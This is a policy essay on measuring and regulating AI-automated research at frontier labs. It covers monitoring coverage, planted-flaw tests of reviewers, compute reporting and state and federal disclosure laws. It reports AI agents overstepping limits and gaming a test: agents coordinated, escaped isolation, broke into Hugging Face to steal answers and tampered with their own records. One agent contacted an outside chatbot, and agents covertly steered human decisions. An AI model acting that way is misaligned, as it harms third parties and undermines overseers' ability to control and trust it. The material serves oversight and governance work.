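If a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff and everything else, its capital share is 80%. If computing costs rise to $18 billion while the rest stays the same, the share rises to 90%. A government would expect this kind of rise as agents took over from people, but a jump in chip prices or one very large training run would have the same effect. Chan and colleagues suggest combining capital share with a breakdown of computing use. If the extra money went on running agents rather than on training, automation is the more likely explanation. Capital share is also easy to report, since companies already track research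 costs for tax.

How researchers spend their time is a more direct sign of change. Chan and colleagues propose software that would use AI to sort what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, directing AI and reviewing its output. If researchers went from spending most of their day writing code to spending most of it reviewing AI output, that would be strong evidence that agents had taken over the coding. The software would also measure how much time people spend on oversight, but not how carefully they review. It would miss any thinking done away from the screen, and staff may reasonably object to being monitored all day.

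### Success rates

Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, and groups the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

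The breakdown by type of work is more informative than the average. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. A government could use these figures to see which jobs still depend on people and how quickly that is changing.

Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, so the success rate can change even when the agents' abilities don't. It may rise as researchers learn what agents do badly and stop asking for it, or fall as they come to trust agents with harder work. Infobae reported OpenAI's warning that such choices may explain part of the rise. Officials could ask companies to rerun a fixed sample of old tasks with each new model, although researchers would have to keep those tasks out of the training data.

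Reported success rates also depend on how a company defines success. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A company that counted those tasks as successes would report a much higher rate than one that counted only unaided work. TechRadar also reported that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

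### Why automation doesn't translate directly into speed

Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl set out in 1967 for parallel computers, shows how far the work that people still do limits the speedup from automation:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \dfrac{p}{s}}$$

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, s is how many times faster AI does that share, and S is the speedup of the whole job.

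Suppose a project used to need 100 days of work, one step after another, and AI takes over 90 of them. If AI works ten times as fast as people, its share takes 9 days. People still need 10 days for theirs, so the project takes 19 days, a 5.3-fold speedup. If AI works 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if AI finished its share instantly, the project would take 10 days, so the speedup can never exceed tenfold.

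If AI then takes over half of the remaining human work, the automated share rises only from 90% to 95%, but the maximum speedup doubles to twentyfold. Chan and colleagues warn that indicators could show a great deal of automation with little acceleration, then barely move when AI takes over the final bottleneck and progress jumps. Officials who waited for a large change in the automated share would miss that jump.

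It would help to ask companies which human steps cause the longest delays, since they have the most reason to automate those steps next. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input.

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, but AI also changes which work a company does. If people do ten days of work as before and agents add 90 days of experiments that nobody would have run otherwise, AI's share is also 90%, but the original work is no faster. The extra experiments may be valuable or nearly worthless. For this reason, a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the share of work done by AI a relatively useless measure. The share is still useful to a government concerned with control,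 because it matters who does the work even when the work isn't getting faster.

Staff surveys measure speed more directly, but nobody knows how to convert their answers into the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress through staff productivity would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this estimate and guesses that making staff work about five times as fast would be enough. METR found that progress roughly doubled when staff reported a twelvefold productivity gain, which lies between the two estimates. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. They may overrate a new tool at first, then underrate it once they are used to it.

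OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. These choices were hypothetical, but they are more meaningful than a guessed multiplier because respondents had to weigh agents against something they value.

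A company can also measure results, such as how quickly its models improve. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimated that frontier models had improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, far less than the doubling at Anthropic. However, OpenAI and Anthropic use different versions of the index and different baseline periods, so the figures don't show that AI is speeding up research less at OpenAI.

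### Where the computing power goes

Computing power limits how many experiments agents can run, so how a company allocates it is a good guide to the company's priorities. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how much they use for pre-training, post-training, experiments, evaluation, internal agents and customers. A shift towards internal agents, especially relative to computing power for customers, would suggest that the company is automating more of its work rather than just expanding its business.

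Anthropic's third measurement covers one week, 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research, and about 12% of that used for research carried out by AI. These figures are conservative because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capabilities equally, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Safety research also usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model (Infobae, *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo*, 2026), so the 6% doesn't mean that only 6% of Anthropic's research effort goes to safety.

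A one-week measurement can also change for irrelevant reasons. If safety work uses 6 units of computing power out of 100 and the company starts a training run that uses another 50 units, safety's share falls to 4% even though the company hasn't cut any safety work. Officials should ask for absolute amounts as well as percentages, over periods long enough to include whole training runs.

Governments also need figures for the whole company. On 7 August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted where staff could run it. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so the total hardly changed. A report on Astra alone would have made it look as if research had slowed sharply.

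*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any limit on AI research depends on regular figures for computing use across the whole company, because prohibited work can otherwise move to unmonitored chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to produce them. Each company would keep a database of all its computing use, measured in hours of chip time, with details such as the type of work, the user and the model. Staff would classify each entry as capability work or something else.

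Companies could cheat most easily when classifying research as capability or safety work, because much of it is both. For example, an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. If the law limited capability work, companies would describe as much of it as possible as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies reframe their activities to get around it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they reject it because it would leave companies no room to use spare computing power for safety. Their compromise is sensible for a limit on capability work, but a separate category for mixed work would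 be better for a simple reporting rule, since officials could then see how much of the total depends on judgement.

### How well people oversee the agents

Anthropic's second measurement covers its most-used internal platform, where about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic reports how much of the agents' activity its monitors cover, how quickly review happens, and how often monitors escalate a case. One automated monitor checks every action before it happens. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 actions.

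The low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed most of their misbehaviour. Pistillo and colleagues point out that automated monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. The claim of complete coverage also applies to only one platform.

Anthropic's roughly 100,000 weekly flags come from a different monitor, which reads agents' transcripts (the records of their work) afterwards and flags one to two in every thousand. Anthropic doesn't report the total number of transcripts, but these figures imply 50 to 100 million a week. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts each week, so roughly one transcript in every one to two million gets a human safety review.

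The employee who gave an agent its task may read the result even if no reviewer reads the transcript, and the 50 cases that people review are the ones the automated system ranked as most urgent. Automated monitoring is unavoidable, because reading all the transcripts would take between 200,000 and 420,000 reviewers. But if each transcript took ten minutes, about 420 full-time reviewers could read every flagged one, so having people read so few of them is a choice.

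OpenAI's published figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' records went to further review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's rate, but the difference does not show that OpenAI is more careful, because the two companies may divide agents' work into records of different lengths, and a company with worse monitors might escalate more false alarms.

Review rates also don't measure whether reviewers notice flaws. The main proposal from Pistillo and colleagues is to test this by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' work and counting how many get through. American regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fake weapons onto airport staff's live X-ray screens and records how often staff spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples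 with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

Suppose a company plants 200 flaws. Its monitors flag 160 for human review, and reviewers recognise 120 of those. The monitors missed 40 flaws, or 20%, but the company as a whole failed to stop 80, or 40%. A reporting standard should require the company-wide figure, because flagging a flaw doesn't help if the reviewer dismisses the warning. It should also require the figure for monitors alone, so that officials can tell whether the company needs better monitors or better reviewers.

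Testing reviewers with planted flaws has limits. A capable agent might sabotage research in a way that nobody thought to test, whereas airport screeners know roughly what a weapon looks like. Reviewers who suspect a test may pay more attention than usual, so the results probably overstate how well they normally do. The company also has to remove every planted flaw before it reaches a real system. Even so, the miss rate is one of the most useful figures a government could request, because a high rate would be hard to dismiss.

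Chan and colleagues propose a related experiment, safer but less realistic, in which a company instructs an AI to sabotage research inside a sealed copy of its systems. Apollo Research has tested automated monitors at both Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in real records of agents' work. It has not tested the people who review what the monitors flag.

Catching a problem is only useful if someone fixes it in time. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the delays from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to repair. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, an agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If OpenAI had reported only the time to review, its response would have looked much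 faster than it was.

The delay could grow sharply in an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks. Reviewers would surely work faster in a crisis, but officials could still see from a lengthening queue that the company was struggling. A company could shorten the queue by letting AI agents close cases, so it should report those cases separately.

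The most obvious indicator of danger seems to be how often AI systems have tried to subvert real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding misbehaviour. But this count is one of the easiest to misread, because it rises when monitoring improves and falls when agents hide their actions well. Companies may also disagree over whether an agent was pursuing its own goal or misunderstood an instruction. Chan and colleagues want each report to include what the agent attempted, how the company found out, how severe the incident was and why it probably happened.

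Planted flaws make these counts easier to interpret. If a company catches half of the flaws it plants and detects 20 real incidents, the true number may be around 40. It is probably higher, because an agent that is trying to hide will be harder to catch than a typical planted flaw.

### Which decisions people keep

An AI agent's authority over large decisions matters more than its share of routine work, because an agent that sets research priorities or approves a training run can affect all the work that follows. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies list which actions their AI systems may take and what human approval each one needs. The list might cover changing production code, starting training runs and deploying models. It would show a company's policy, but practice might differ if staff grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them.

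Chan and colleagues propose a short survey after each major decision to find out how AI was used in practice. Staff would say whether AI had suggested the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged. Their answers would be subjective, and people have some reason to understate how much they relied on AI.

Pistillo and colleagues ask for a list of decisions that a company promises never to delegate to AI agents, such as approving large training runs, deploying a model internally or shutting agents down. Companies would also have to describe any case in which an agent made one of these decisions anyway. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but hasn't said which ones.

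A promise to keep a person in charge is worth little if that person always agrees with the AI. In an Anthropic trial, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly favouring 86% of the time. Some would have picked it anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to give decision-makers some deliberately flawed proposals and report how many they reject. Officials would then know whether a person who approves every training run can recognise a bad one.

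Another proposed measure is how much computing power agents may use for experiments without asking anyone. Two agents with the same automation level can differ greatly in what they are allowed to do. One might be allowed only to make existing code run faster, while another could design and train a new kind of model. The measure has to cover groups of agents as well as individuals. If 1,000 agents can each use ten chips and can coordinate, together they can use 10,000 chips.

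Who comes up with the main ideas is another sign of who directs the research. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited it with key insights. Post-training and safety monitoring researchers credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. These are a few people's recollections, and researchers may give themselves too much credit. But a count of code or agent hours would not show this change.

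### Keeping the figures useful

Some indicators are already close to their maximum. AI writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its main codebase, so that figure can rise by less than ten percentage points, however much more AI does. The share of work at AL3 or above also has little room to rise. Benchmarks can reach their limit too. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. Three indicators should stay informative for longer: the share of lines of research that AI leads from start to finish, the miss rate for planted flaws, and the computing power that agents control.

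Companies might overstate how much of their research is automated to impress investors and customers, or understate it to keep regulators away. Officials are less likely to be misled if they request several indicators that should move together. If a company reports little automation while its capital share and internal use of agents are rising fast, officials can ask it to explain the mismatch.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use Epoch AI's work on classifying research, but OpenAI publishes success rates for different types of task and Anthropic publishes automation levels. If both used common definitions and reported both measures for the same list of tasks, outsiders could compare the companies for the first time. The list would need regular updates, because the tasks will change and most of these indicators record automation that has already happened.

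Chan and colleagues single out four indicators for confidential reporting to governments: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the allocation of computing power, and capital share. They suggest governments might collect these indicators as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but recreate the problem with averages, because one company could automate nearly all of its research while the industry's figure barely changed. Officials need each company's figures, even if they publish only the total.

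## What companies must report by law, and what bills would add

California, New York and the European Union require companies to provide information about severe risks, including some risks from models they use only internally. No American or European law specifies which figures companies must report about automated research.

Internal models often carry more risk than the versions customers get. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, and may let agents change code or start training runs. But most regulatory duties begin when a product reaches the market. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) found gaps in how each of the main laws covers models that never reach the market.

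### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year counts as "large" and has extra duties.

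Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

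New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly the same provisions on internal use as California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident rather than 15 days, and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It also requires large developers to register with the state and renew every two years. California has no register, so officials have to work out who is covered, which is hard. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only company publicly known in late January 2026 to meet California's definition of a large frontier developer. Others may well have met it, but outsiders often don't know how much computing power a company has used.

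Both states require companies to review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively". If a company gave a new model to 100 researchers for a month, its lawyers could reasonably argue that this was or was not extensive use. Both states also require a public report on each new model, but only when outsiders get access to it.

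The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It does not expressly mention internal deployment, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act could cover it. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, including for its own use. An internal research agent would probably count as an AI system because it combines a model with tools and access. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not cover AI that speeds up commercial model development. Nobody has yet tested either interpretation.

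The EU's Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. But they must give regulators a detailed report on a model's abilities only when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive the company's safety framework, which describes its processes in general terms.

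All three regimes also work poorly for models that keep changing. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, but the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose. California and New York will eventually get a quarterly summary, but not the test results behind it, and neither law includes a way to check the summary's accuracy.

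### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. The agents began coordinating, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, essentially to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role days later, according to KQED.

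OpenAI did not have to report the hack to California. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The reason is fairly clear from the definition of a critical safety incident, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) sets out. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and neither was reported. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the theft of test answers falls far short of that.

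The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Tampering with records looks like an attempt to do that. But the behaviour must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and OpenAI could dispute that it did. IFP concluded that New York's law would not have required disclosure either.

Some of California's duties did apply. OpenAI's framework had to address the risk that internal models evade oversight, and its quarterly summaries had to cover catastrophic risks from internal use. Neither duty would have required OpenAI to describe the break-in. OpenAI did not yet have to publish the report required for new models on one of the models involved, because it had not released that model.

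The EU's Code of Practice was more likely to apply, since it treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable at any stage of a model's life. But OpenAI could have argued that it didn't apply, because the AI Act excludes testing before a model is on the market or in service, and these agents were being tested.

A company can still face legal consequences for an incident it had no duty to report. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that poor safeguards led to the Hugging Face hack and at least 80 other cyber incidents involving OpenAI's agents (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). If that count is right, the state would have learned of many more incidents under a lower reporting threshold.

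According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked the state to change the law so that companies must monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. This wording closely fits the Hugging Face case, but it leaves out incidents that are more worrying for automated research. An agent that sabotaged OpenAI's own safety research, or interfered with the training of its successor, would harm no third party.

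A better rule would cover any agent that escapes the company's limits or deceives its monitors, regardless of who is harmed. It would need a minimum severity, because Anthropic's main monitor alone blocked more than 21,000 actions in August. Companies could be required to report individually only the cases where an agent succeeds, and to give a count of blocked attempts, which would keep the number of reports manageable.

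### The bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill (H.R. 9925), would create similar duties nationally. Large developers would publish a framework and send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Each day of a violation would count separately, so a report filed 30 days late could cost up to $30 million.

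The bill's most useful change is that loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company might claim that it never lost control of agents it could still switch off.

The FRONTIER Act would add little about automated research. A company could file a truthful risk summary every quarter without stating how much of its research is done by AI. Officials could set the format of these reports, which might let them ask for particular figures, but the bill doesn't require them to ask.

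The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, deals with automated research more directly. As IFP describes it, companies would have to report on internal models, including any that "when unprompted" have shown they can materially accelerate or automate AI research. But people start most automated research by giving an agent a task, so the rule, read literally, could miss an agent that carries out a whole research project on request.

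Neither bill appears close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act before two House committees in September, and IFP listed the AI Incident Reporting Act as a current bill in August. In mid-November, Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) still described the federal government as leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

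### Protecting employees who speak up

Incident reports depend on a company recognising a problem and admitting it. Employees can reveal problems the company has missed or hidden, if they can do so without ending their careers.

SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would normally include a safety researcher, but it might not include an engineer who noticed that agents had begun approving training runs. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates on any investigation. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent whistleblower protection in New York's law, and the FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers.

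The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would strengthen federal protection for people who report AI security vulnerabilities, legal violations or dangers to the public. It was still pending when IFP reviewed it in August, and it will lapse in January with the others. Companies may worry that a disgruntled employee could use such a law as cover for leaking trade secrets. Lawmakers can limit that risk by protecting disclosures to the government rather than to the press. With that limit, whistleblower protection is among the least burdensome measures, since it requires almost nothing of a company with no wrongdoing to report.

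Whistleblowing is a poor substitute for regular reports, and it will probably become less effective as automation spreads. If agents do most of the work, fewer people will be in a position to notice when something goes wrong. Those who do notice must also realise that the problem matters legally and accept some risk to their careers.

### Reporting on the research itself

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed a reporting system specifically for automated research. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* borrows from the rules that require companies listed on American stock exchanges to file quarterly reports, and a separate notice when something important happens. AI companies would file quarterly figures on how far their research is automated, and an extra report within four business days of discovering a material change.

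Companies would have to report figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of agents' output that a person examined. They could supplement these with their own estimates. They would also have to show that human oversight is meaningful, which requires, among other things, that supervisors can properly assess each distinct action that agents take in research. No large company could meet that condition if it were read literally. Anthropic's agents, for example, make more than a billion monitored decisions a month. Regulators would therefore have to decide which actions are important enough to need individual review.

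The four-day rule matters because quarterly reports can be months out of date. If agents began approving large training runs the day after a company filed, officials relying on quarterly reports alone might not find out for three months. Under ARI's rule, they would know within about a week of the company noticing.

It is hard to decide what counts as "material". Courts have spent decades working out which facts are material to an investor, but nobody has done this for automated research. Companies might report anything from every new tool to almost nothing, depending on how cautious or secretive they are. Regulators could avoid much of this inconsistency by listing reportable events in advance, such as the first time an agent approves a large training run or leads every task in a line of research.

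ARI's plan is a proposal, not a bill, and California may act sooner. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop AI safety rules, two years after he vetoed a tougher bill. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November and are not yet law. They would expand incident reporting and let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which Random Lengths News describes as a model designing its own successor without human input.

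California would need a way to measure how close a company is to such a cap, and automation levels are an obvious candidate. A model that designs its successor with no human input would be at automation level 5 (AL5). A company can stay below AL5 by having a person approve everything, so reporting should start at AL4.

The table compares what officials would learn about two events: a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, and agents starting to approve large training runs.

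| Law or proposal | Break-in at another company, nobody hurt | Agents start approving training runs |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No report due | Only if the company mentions it in a quarterly risk summary |
| RAISE Act | No report due | Only if the company mentions it in a quarterly risk summary |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably reportable, if the law covers the model | Only if the company decides its earlier risk assessment no longer holds |
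| FRONTIER Act | Probably reportable within 72 hours | Only if the company mentions it in a quarterly risk summary |
| ARI's blueprint | Reportable promptly | Reportable within four business days, if the change counts as material |

### Which companies should have to report

None of these proposals covers every AI start-up, so compliance costs are a less serious objection than they would be to a rule that did. ARI would cover only developers that have passed 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold, but its framework and quarterly summaries would be required only of developers that also have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

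Revenue is a poor test for deciding which companies must report on automated research, because a company could raise billions from investors, sell nothing and use its models only to build better ones. It would still have to report incidents under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, but it would not have to file the quarterly summaries of internal risk. ARI's spending test would cover such a company.

Computing thresholds have a different flaw, which is that they become outdated as training gets more efficient. At the current pace, in 18 months a developer could match a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations using about a sixteenth as many, well below the threshold. The leading companies would probably stay covered because they keep using more computing power, but the companies just behind them might not.

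The FRONTIER Act is too rigid because it lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. California's rule is more flexible. Section 22757.14 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting on 1 January 2027, whether and how to update the law's definitions.

In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues suggest that the strongest duties should fall on companies whose AI is at the frontier of research ability or passes some threshold for it. This criterion targets the actual concern, but officials would need test results from internal models to know which companies it covered, and they may have no right to those results until the rule applies. A sensible compromise would be to use computing power and spending to decide who must register, then use the registered companies' test results to decide who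 must report in detail.

### Risk summaries or research figures

IFP wants the law to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents, and publish the documents that describe how their models should behave. None of the bills it reviewed would require companies to publish those documents. IFP also wants companies to share figures on the research itself, such as how they divide their computing power, but voluntarily.

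IFP doesn't argue for this split at length, but the split fits the rest of its plan. IFP wants rules to target serious harms, and a company's safety procedures are more closely connected to harm than its training methods. It also generally favours publication over confidential reporting, and a legal duty to publish research figures would be hard to write without exposing at least a few valuable discoveries. Another, more practical argument for the split is that figures such as the share of code written by AI go out of date.

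Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring both, in a standard form, because risk summaries can't show whether an intelligence explosion is likely or has begun. To improve the weak estimates of the returns to research effort, for example, economists need to know how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Voluntary reporting won't reliably supply this information, because companies decide what to publish, and those with the most to hide can choose to publish nothing.

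The two positions are fairly close, because Chan and colleagues would send the figures to governments and outside auditors, which avoids most of the problems with publishing them. For that kind of reporting, they have the better argument. General summaries are flexible and easy to produce, but officials can't use them to compare companies or track changes over time.

Unlike voluntary reporting, mandatory reporting might lead a company to stop measuring anything it would have to report. The law should therefore require companies to take a short list of measurements and disclose the results. ARI proposes a good way to keep the measures from becoming outdated, in which Congress would set broad categories and regulators would choose and update the specific measures.

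### Public or confidential

IFP argues that public reports let outside experts study the trends and improve the government's response. It points out that such reporting was once normal. In 2020, for example, OpenAI published detailed information about the design, training and data of GPT-3. IFP also thinks the danger of helping rivals is manageable, because leading companies in the United States and China probably already know most of the general technical facts.

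That argument is persuasive for figures on how much a company has automated, but less so for explanations of how. Knowing that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August gives a rival almost nothing it can copy, but knowing which bottleneck Anthropic had removed, and how, might save that rival months. Even the percentage could do some harm if competitors concluded from it that they were falling behind and needed to hurry.

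ARI would keep company filings confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Companies would publish summaries of only their safety, evaluation and oversight work, which is less commercially sensitive, and the government would publish combined figures each year. The FRONTIER Act instead lets a company redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it must publish, but the company has to explain why and give officials the full version. The same rule would work well for reports on automated research, because a company could protect itself from rivals without keeping evidence from the government.

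Confidential reporting has its own drawbacks. Outside researchers can't correct mistakes in filings they never see, and officials could receive an alarming report and do nothing. Aggregate figures may also arrive too late. Under the FRONTIER Act, the first annual summary of incidents would be due by 1 January 2028, about two months before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. A quarterly public summary would be much more useful and would not need to identify any company's methods.

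### Federal law and the states

A company operating in several states could soon face several sets of rules. It might have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, using different forms. Illinois has since passed a law requiring outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Overlapping rules waste effort, and sending sensitive reports to many state offices means they could be stolen from more places.

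The FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, some state AI laws. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. It is unclear whether the word "new" would exempt existing laws such as SB 53. States could still protect children, apply general laws and set rules for their own use of AI. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive because that subject isn't on the list of those blocked.

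This could be a bad trade for overseeing automated research. The bill would replace California's narrow definition of an incident with a better one. But it would probably stop California from requiring companies to report automation levels as part of managing catastrophic risk, without requiring those reports federally. If the federal rules proved too weak, states could not add stronger ones, and Congress might take years to do so.

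Governments can avoid duplicate paperwork without blocking state laws. SB 53 already lets California accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. ARI would extend this idea to its whole plan, so that complying with federal law would satisfy any state requirement that covered the same conduct and was no more protective. States could still go further, so rules would vary somewhat between them, which wouldn't fully satisfy companies that want one national rule. Congress could reduce the burden further by setting a single form and deadline for incident reports, while letting states require information that the federal form doesn't cover.

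## Checking what companies report

A company's quarterly risk summary reflects either what the company believes about itself or what it wants officials to believe. Even an honest company can be wrong, and neither California's law nor New York's gives officials a way to tell whether a company is reporting what it believes.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that both limited ability and poor incentives can make a company's checks on its own models unreliable. People who have built a model together tend to share assumptions about it and keep their doubts to themselves. Managers eager to release it may also press the safety team to ask a narrower question or sign off early. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning of what can happen when a company under commercial pressure certifies too much of its own work.

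Even an accurate report can mislead if it covers only the public version of a model and leaves out the riskier one that researchers use internally.

A checker needs the records behind a company's report, such as test logs, incident files and figures on computing use. Interviews can show whether staff follow the written policies. The checker also needs to be independent, with no shares in the company and no reason to fear losing work over an unfavorable finding. It must also be free to publish its findings, since a company could otherwise commission several reviews and release only the most favorable one.

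### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, is a good test of how much an outside check can add. In the February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it could not fully automate AI research. Because Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, it concluded that the risk was low in those fields too. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

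Anthropic gave a small METR team material that the public did not see, including the survey questions, an internal review of the risk report, some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and examples of the model's mistakes. The team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result would not have ruled out a substantial risk.

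Five of the 16 employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been judging a different threshold or lowered their opinion of the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question. In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) described this as counting a missing response as a negative one.

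The follow-up could also have biased the result, because Anthropic didn't check whether any of the other eleven had misread the question in a way that made their answers more reassuring. METR rated this a minor fault and had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The wording may also have led people to give low estimates, because one table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

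METR also objected to the reasoning built on the survey. It said Anthropic had not explicitly argued that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity. It added that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration of research, which could happen while people still chose its direction.

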